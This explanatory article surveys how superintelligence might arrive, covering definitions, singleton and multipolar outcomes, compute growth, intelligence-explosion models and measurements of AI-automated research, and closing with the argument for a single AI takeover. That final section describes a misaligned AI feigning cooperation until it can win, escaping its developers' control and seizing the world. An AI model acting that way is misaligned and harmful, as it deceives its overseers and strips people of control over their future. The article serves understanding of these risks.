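# How Superintelligence Might Arrive: Takeover, Singleton and Integrated Futures

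## What superintelligence is and how the scenarios differ

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far above that of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It could in principle be biological, but writers on the subject now almost always mean artificial intelligence (AI). Other definitions differ slightly in how capable it must be. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* includes his phrase and a newer definition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to its development.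 The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

Most scenarios pass through a lower milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the median person as the measure. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman in much of what it does, because present systems already exceed people at many tasks. They define superintelligence by comparison with a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology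 because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, don't qualify because each excels in a single domain. An AI that only matched the best human expert in every field wouldn't qualify either. Forecasters who give different dates for superintelligence may therefore be using different definitions as well as expecting different rates of progress.

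CBS News reported in September 2026 that no one had yet built a superintelligence and that experts disagreed widely about when anyone would. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates one to ten years, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute holds that today's systems are nowhere near people's general capabilities. The news since then supports the shorter estimates. On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for AI self-improvement in its own safety assessment (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Four days later a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported the claim, though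 Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* already treats the hypothesis as proved. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, concluded that what now holds models back is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence. Even if he is right, know-how and experimentation are a large part of most fields, and the definitions above require superiority in virtually all fields.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together, because software has advantages that brains lack. Engineers can copy a program together with everything it has learned, pause it, run it faster on better hardware and let thousands of copies share their experience. These advantages grow as computers improve. They also stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It could not play provably perfect chess,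 for instance, because the tree of possible games is too large to search.

### Takeoff, alignment and takeover

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Estimates of how long it will last range from months to decades. A short takeoff leaves rivals little time to catch up and governments little time to intervene, so its length affects who ends up in charge.

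An AI system is aligned when its goals are those its developers intended, and misaligned when they differ. Those intentions need not be good, so a perfectly aligned system could serve a dictator. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in September that even if alignment succeeds, superintelligences would still obey "a tiny handful of people".

A takeover is the seizure of lasting control over the world against the will of most people. AI systems, or people using them, could carry it out. Many accounts of takeover depend on what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) specifies that the holder must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. A company with the world's best AI model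 does not meet this condition while a rival or a government can still shut down its data centres.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. Many independent agents may pursue their own aims within a singleton, as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

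Singletons are appealing because all of them can solve global coordination problems. For example, a singleton could end an arms race that no single state dares to leave. The danger is that nothing outside a singleton can correct it. When a state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate and its neighbours can overtake it, but people under a bad singleton have nowhere else to go, and there is no rival to overtake it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend is suggestive but weak evidence, because no step in it has yet removed all rivals.

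The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several actors keep comparable power after superintelligence arrives. Some writers go further and imagine an integrated future, in which networks of people, institutions and AI systems have superhuman capability and no single mind is in charge.

### Four technical routes

Genewein and colleagues set out four routes from AGI to superintelligence. One is scaling, which continues the growth in model size, data and computing power that has driven AI so far. It is the only route with a past record to which forecasters can fit a model. The main uncertainty is whether capability will rise smoothly or in jumps as scale increases, and how much the gains will shrink at the largest scales. Data may run short first, because developers could exhaust the supply of high-quality human text this decade. Training a model on its own unimproved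 output tends to degrade it. Developers can get better results by using computing power to improve the output first, or by letting models learn from simulations, but nobody knows how far these methods can make up for the shortage.

A new paradigm would replace today's method, in which developers train a large neural network to predict human-made data and then refine it. The main uncertainty about this route is that such breakthroughs are nearly unpredictable. Developers would probably search hardest for a new paradigm if scaling hit a ceiling. One possible ceiling is the hypothesized "abstraction barrier", which would prevent systems trained on human concepts from forming fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with a thought experiment about a model trained only on texts from before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general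 relativity, but they leave open whether the barrier exists.

Many AI agents of roughly human ability might together form a superintelligence, even if no single system gets much smarter. A research institute similarly solves problems that none of its members could solve alone. Someone could design such a collective, or it could grow out of a market for AI services. The main uncertainty is how group abilities emerge, which researchers understand poorly in any complex system. Human groups gain much from their members' different skills, and it is unclear whether near-identical copies of one model would gain as much.

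In recursive improvement, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Such a loop has no precedent on which to base a forecast. It could accelerate explosively, fade quickly or do anything in between.

The four can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others. For example, more compute can run more agents, and agents can do research on new paradigms. The four also share some obstacles. Chips, energy and investment may not keep up, and discoveries may get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Improving AI requires a reliable way to score its work, and people cannot easily grade work that is beyond them. Governments might slow development on purpose after an accident or a public backlash. Genewein and colleagues treat how much each obstacle matters as an open research question.

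### How fast effective compute grows

Behind all four routes lies the supply of effective compute, a measure that combines the quantity of hardware with the efficiency of the programs that run on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors:

- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar.
- Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware.
- Better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the compute, which is worth a factor of 3.

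The factors multiply because each improves on the result of the others, giving 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the study rounds down to 10 times a year. At that rate, the total gain is 1,000 times after three years and 10 billion times after ten. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, 10 billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive.

Errors in the factors multiply as well. One estimate puts algorithmic progress at 6 times a year instead of 3, which would raise the product to 22.5. The spending factor, however, must eventually fall, since no industry can multiply its investment by 2.5 every year indefinitely. Even without it, hardware and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed task by a factor of at least 4 each year, by the study's conservative estimate. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under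 $1,000 in ten. Even if the best models stopped improving, almost anyone could eventually afford results that now take a laboratory's budget. Actual savings could be smaller if useful work comes to require ever larger models.

Ten times the effective compute, however, may not produce ten times the capability. When effective compute grows tenfold each year, capability will grow exponentially if it is proportional to compute, but only linearly if each further step needs ten times as much compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which relation will hold.

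### Takahashi's four outcomes and six constraints

Compute and algorithms do not determine who holds power. Recursive improvement inside one secretive laboratory could give that laboratory, or its AI, a decisive lead, while the same process in several countries at once could leave them evenly matched. A collective of agents might be an open market or a million centrally directed copies of one model. Scaling both concentrates and spreads capabilities, since the largest training runs favour the richest companies, while falling costs make older capabilities available to everyone else.

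Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, distinguishes four outcomes according to how limits on AI would shape the balance of power. In the singleton outcome, one superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the multipolar outcome, a superintelligence could gain such an advantage, but treaties, politics or the interplay of rival agents prevent it. In the ecosystem outcome, AI stops improving before any agent can reach that point, and many agents come to depend on one another and on people. Society could not switch them off, just as it could not switch off the power grid. In the upper-bound outcome, AI stays below the human level and never learns to operate without human instructions.

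Six constraints decide between them:

1. Autonomy: can a machine cope with a wide range of situations without instructions? If not, the upper-bound outcome follows.
2. Self-improvement: can an AI design a better version of itself with the same computing power? This is easier if its structure divides into modules that it can improve one at a time.
3. Energy: erasing one bit of information costs at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Computers use several thousand times that to switch a single element, so physics permits cheap machines with the computing power of a brain, but performance far beyond it would take a great deal of energy on conventional hardware.
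4. Physical infrastructure: new hardware requires experiments, and experiments take as long as the physical processes they test.
5. Relative advantage: many problems grow so fast in difficulty that extra computing power yields only logarithmic gains. To outwit its rivals reliably, an agent would need orders of magnitude more power than they have.
6. Locality: signals travel no faster than light. An agent spread over a large area responds slowly, and its distant copies cannot always stay in agreement.

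A singleton has to overcome or evade all of them. Takahashi suggests that an agent could do this by seizing most of the world's computing resources, or by repeatedly rebuilding its own hardware until others could no longer close its early lead. He adds that a chance advantage could become permanent if its holder exploited it before the others caught up.

The constraint on relative advantage is the weakest part of this argument. It depends on how much computation exact solutions require, but Genewein and colleagues point out that approximations often perform very well with a small fraction of that computation. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player while searching only a tiny part of the game. Takahashi also assumes that inventions spread at a constant rate and that imbalances of power even out in time. Whether they would do so during a fast takeoff is one of the main disputes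 between those who expect a singleton and those who do not.

The table places nine scenarios on this scheme and adds the question of who holds power.

| Scenario | Nearest outcome in Takahashi's scheme | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates its own research | Singleton or multipolar, depending on the leader's margin | Open |
| A single AI takes over | Singleton | The AI |
| AI 2027: a race between companies and states | Multipolar at first, with a pull towards a singleton | AI systems or a few people |
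| A few people take power with obedient AI | Singleton | A small group |
| Gradual loss of human control | Ecosystem or multipolar | No one in particular; people lose influence |
| AI 2040: delay by international agreement | Multipolar | States that keep to the agreement |
| Many AI services and agents | Ecosystem or multipolar | Many owners and agents |
| People and AI as one collective intelligence | Ecosystem | Networks of people, institutions and AI |
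| AI as normal technology | Ecosystem of limited systems, or upper bound | People and existing institutions |

Two of the placements are approximate. Takahashi defines a singleton as a superintelligent agent, so a clique that rules through obedient AI fits Bostrom's broader definition better. "AI as normal technology" is a view about how slowly people and firms adopt new tools, but none of the six constraints concerns the speed of adoption.

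## AI that automates its own research: the intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. I. J. Good gave the original argument for one in 1965. His ultraintelligent machine would surpass people in intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than they can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument tacitly relies on repetition, with each machine building a successor that is a better designer than itself.

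Repeated self-improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion. If a machine is twice as good at research as its predecessor but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, progress continues at the same pace, and if it is three times as hard, progress slows down. Most of the later debate is about whether the machines' ability would grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

### The mechanism

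*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the modern version of the argument. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote it with others including senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate their own research. This version requires less than Good's, because AI has to surpass people only at AI research rather than at everything.

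As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to the workforce that builds better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. Earlier technologies had similar loops, since better chips run better tools for designing chips, but people still did most of the work in each round. With automated AI research, the human share would shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that AI automates, because it is digital, has many clear measures of success and is familiar to AI companies, which do it themselves.

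The automated workforce could be very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI with the skill of a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a case in which the effective workforce starts much smaller. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought,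 10 million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts. Later efficiency gains would then have to enlarge the workforce.

Part of this automation has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite self-reported figures from Anthropic. The share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI did on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The systems still fail in ways that require people to step in. GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

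### A toy model and a growth equation

Eth and Davidson explain the dynamics with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the third doubling takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last but has only twice as many researchers, so progress keeps slowing.

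If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first still takes two months, but the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. Research gets harder in both cases, but in this one the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into eight months.

Economists have an equation for the same contest, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives technology:

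Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings when Ord applies it to AI:

- A is the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research work a given amount of computing power yields.
- Ȧ is the speed at which A increases.
- L is the total amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each unit of labour.
- λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
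- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the faster research gets harder.

Once AI does all the research, labour is the computing power assigned to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software: L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

Ȧ = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Let p = 1 + λ − β be the exponent of A. Ord calls this exponent r, but Chan and colleagues use r for the returns to research effort, λ/β. Both p and λ/β exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

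Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With computing power fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ − β is 0.4, each later doubling takes 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 4.5 months. If λ − β is −0.3, the ratio is 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and the second takes about 7.4 months.

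| Doubling | Months if λ − β = 0.4 | Months if λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Third | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 2.6 | 11.2 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| First ten together | 23 | 182 |

In the first case, the total time for all the doublings converges to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 25 months. The first ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000 and take 23 months, while the next ten take about six weeks. In the second case, the first ten take 15 years, and the total time grows without limit. Which case applies depends on a modest difference between two numbers that nobody can measure precisely.

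Ord notes that the equation also leaves out gains in intelligence. It describes an explosion of efficiency, with ever more copies of an AI that already matches human researchers. A vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one brilliant one. Software research can improve quality as well as quantity, so Ord regards the model as a rough lower bound.

### Estimates of the returns to research

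Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. For image recognition, the research group Epoch estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently systems learn from data by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition more relevant to frontier AI than the other four. Only chess has a central estimate below the boundary of 1, though most of these programs are very different from modern language models.

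Chan and colleagues rely on a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation works like the first example above. The averages for the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 1.31, so about 8.5 doublings multiply it by ten. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and round up to nine doublings, which together take 17 months.

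The λ of 1.40 is doubtful. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way, and Chan and colleagues also list such duplication as an obstacle. If λ were 1 and β were still 1.01, progress would not accelerate. But refitting the same data with a lower λ would probably lower β too. If the ratio of the two stayed the same, β would be about 0.72 and the forecast would still roughly hold, with the tenfold pace arriving after about 23 months instead of 17.

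The ratio is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, so their result depends on where they drew each field's boundaries. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, and some of the gains they attribute to better software may have needed that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. However, r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out the large improvements that developers have made to models after their main training.

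The equation also may not apply at such speeds. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, while an explosion would involve double-digit rates or more. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

Progress could still be fast at first if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Nor can r stay above 1 forever, because computing and physics set limits, though nobody knows how far above today's systems those limits are.

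### The dispute over compute and the other bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues identify four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time.

The dispute over computing power is the least settled. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu concluded in 2025 that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not remove this limit by themselves. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let a company train a stronger model on the same chips, and experiments would then have to be large enough to be informative about that model. Under this limit, millions of automated researchers would still have to wait for chips, as a few thousand human researchers do.

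Those who expect an explosion reply that experiments don't have to grow that way. Developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and a better research workforce might find better methods of prediction. Eth and Davidson add that algorithmic progress has in the past reduced the computing power that experiments need. But the value of some improvements is clear only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains when computing power is plentiful, so a laboratory that tested only small models could have underrated it. Chan and colleagues rightly call the evidence mixed, because the dispute is about how well small experiments predict large ones, and the companies hold most of the data on that.

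A shortage of data is a smaller problem for AI research than for most subjects. Even if human-written text runs short, a model can learn mathematics and programming by attempting problems and checking whether its attempts succeed. It can likewise learn AI research by changing a training program, running it and seeing whether the result improves. This method would be much slower in biology, where a laboratory test may take weeks. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that excel at AI research before it produced systems that excel at biology, and the broad superiority that defines superintelligence would arrive later.

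Some tasks may take longer to automate. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and people do the last tenth at the old speed, the job finishes only ten times faster. Davidson, Anton Korinek and two co-authors showed in July 2026 that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could still, in principle, produce an explosion. Their result is mathematical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard.

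Finally, a large training run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, or by finding more efficient training methods. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much time this would save. Overall, they conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

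### Generation time

When p is greater than 1, the equation predicts infinite efficiency at a definite date, such as 25 months from the start in the first example. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called an asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since something would stop the process first. His correction concerns whether growth faster than exponential has to approach such a line at all.

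Smooth growth can also follow a path that the commonly used equation, with its fixed power p, doesn't cover. If the speed of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), growth outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

The bigger problem is that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous. In practice, a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time. If every generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite improvement, however large, so the total for the year is also finite.

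Suppose, for example, that each generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus its square. Starting from 2, ability grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but ability remains finite after any number of generations. If ability grew continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord proves that ability has a vertical asymptote if and only if it grows without limit and the generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Generations of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many could take place in that time. Generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum exceeds every limit. The size of the improvements matters little, because a fixed improvement in each generation is enough to produce an asymptote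 if generation times shrink fast enough, and even enormous improvements can't produce one if they don't.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a clear case in 1985. Suppose chips double in speed every two years and AI takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast and needs one year for the next, then half a year for the one after that, and so on, so chip speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff's model satisfies both of Ord's conditions, but it requires companies to develop and build new chips in days, then in seconds.

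Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Rewriting the program that surrounds a model can take seconds, but it improves only a small part of the system. Better training methods take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. In the first worked example, the fourth doubling takes less time than a large training run, which lasts three months. The smooth equation becomes unreliable at about that point, although a single generation could still bring more than one doubling.

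He therefore thinks it plausible that growth will go through several phases. First, human research produces exponential growth, as it does now. AI then shortens the generation time, and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, until it approaches a ceiling and levels off. The ceiling might be well below the physical limits of intelligence, for example because the training data lack information about important fields.

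The process could still be fast and dangerous. If automation made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord's result does make an explosion harder to recognise. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not lead to an asymptote if the pattern continued, even though it looks like the start of a runaway process. He recommends that companies report their generation times, which would be better evidence of how far the acceleration can go than growth rates alone.

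### Software, chips and factories

So far C, the computing power assigned to research, has been fixed. An explosion under this condition is called a software explosion, because AI improves algorithms, data and training methods on existing chips. This is the fastest form, since improved software can be used in further research almost at once. It is also the easiest for outsiders to miss. Many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips and the computing power used in training, and Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would quickly make such measures out of date.

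In a chip-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips and the processes for making them, so C grows along with A. AI already helps with chip design, but the laboratory benefits only after factories have produced the new chips, which typically takes years.

A full-stack explosion would also automate production, with robots building the chips and the factories. This would loosen the hardware limits that remain in a software explosion. It would be the slowest to begin, because mines, power stations and construction sites have to expand first. It would also involve far more companies and governments than research in a single laboratory. The three forms could follow one another, as software advances speed up work on chips and robots.

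The form an intelligence explosion takes therefore affects the balance of power. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a laboratory with a six-month lead would be ahead by what now takes five years. If the explosion ran on software alone, the laboratory's rivals might not know it was happening. The takeover scenario depends on whether such a lead would be enough for one project to control the world.

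### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

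The interviewees mostly agreed that AI would first speed up programming, then carry out parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. They disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Participants cited compute as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five.

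Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was in judging ideas rather than generating them. A PhD student said that a few ideas have most of the impact, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick them out. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional. If that is right, an automated workforce could write millions of competent papers without making much progress, and the number of researchers in the growth equation would be misleading.

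Several things could explain why company and university researchers differ, and neither group is a neutral judge. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail. They are also more likely to have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

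The sample was small and not random. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. Field and colleagues present the interviews as a record of participants' reasons at the time, not as a measure of consensus. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The expectation of internal use has held up well. A year later, evaluators working inside Anthropic studied three models more capable than anything it had released.

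### How much AI speeds up research today

Early tests of AI's effect on individual workers were discouraging. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed software developers on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later trial, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. The true gain may have been larger, because the experiment lacked some of the developers and tasks that stood to benefit most.

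The gains seem bigger inside AI companies, though estimates vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies more than double the output per researcher, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not be enough to work out how fast the company as a whole is progressing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, or about eight times as fast under the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic said it would take a speedup of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. The same staff survey can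 therefore imply that an intelligence explosion is under way or that overall progress has barely changed, depending on how individual productivity is converted into company progress.

A more direct approach is to measure the models. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring in place by then. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR found in May that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and then invited METR to examine the claim.

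METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they had access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with employees. They concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

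Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard test results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Anthropic's estimates had already been climbing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from Zvi's newsletter, notes that a document published with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

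| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Below its twofold threshold |
| Late September | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Before 5 November | Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR, from Anthropic's test index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| 5 November | METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

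The last increase, from 1.7 to 1.9, comes from including unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes about 80% of it to AI. Anthropic's threshold concerns only AI's contribution. At that share, AI has raised Anthropic's speed to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of double, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be on either side of double. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless interprets the findings as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold.

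Outsiders can't check this judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. The redactions cover much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

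It gave little weight to an informal poll in which employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. In addition, the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can score answers automatically and have concentrated their training.

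AI's performance in everyday research looks less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's earlier trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This is compatible with a doubled pace of research at Anthropic, where employees told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers, because AI can be a very useful assistant well before it can run a long project unaided. However, the growth equation assumes that AI does all the research, and Naam's data are more directly relevant to how soon that will be true.

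## A single AI takes over the world

In this scenario, one AI system pursuing its own goals escapes its developers' control, becomes more powerful than everyone else combined and decides the future alone. The most prominent people warning of this today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. They published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists as a separate risk that people could seize power with an AI that obeys them.

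The argument has five premises:

1. Orthogonality: an AI's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent AI need not have good goals.
2. Instrumental convergence: most goals give an AI reason to survive and to gather resources.
3. Unreliable training: developers cannot be sure that training gives an AI the goals they intended.
4. Strategic cooperation: a capable AI with other goals would cooperate with people until it could win without them.
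5. Decisive advantage: one system could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take control.

Someone who accepts the first four and rejects the last should still expect dangerous AI systems, but no single ruler among them.

### Intelligence and final goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Such skill can serve any end, so he holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi. Bostrom thinks an AI with a goal this simple would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

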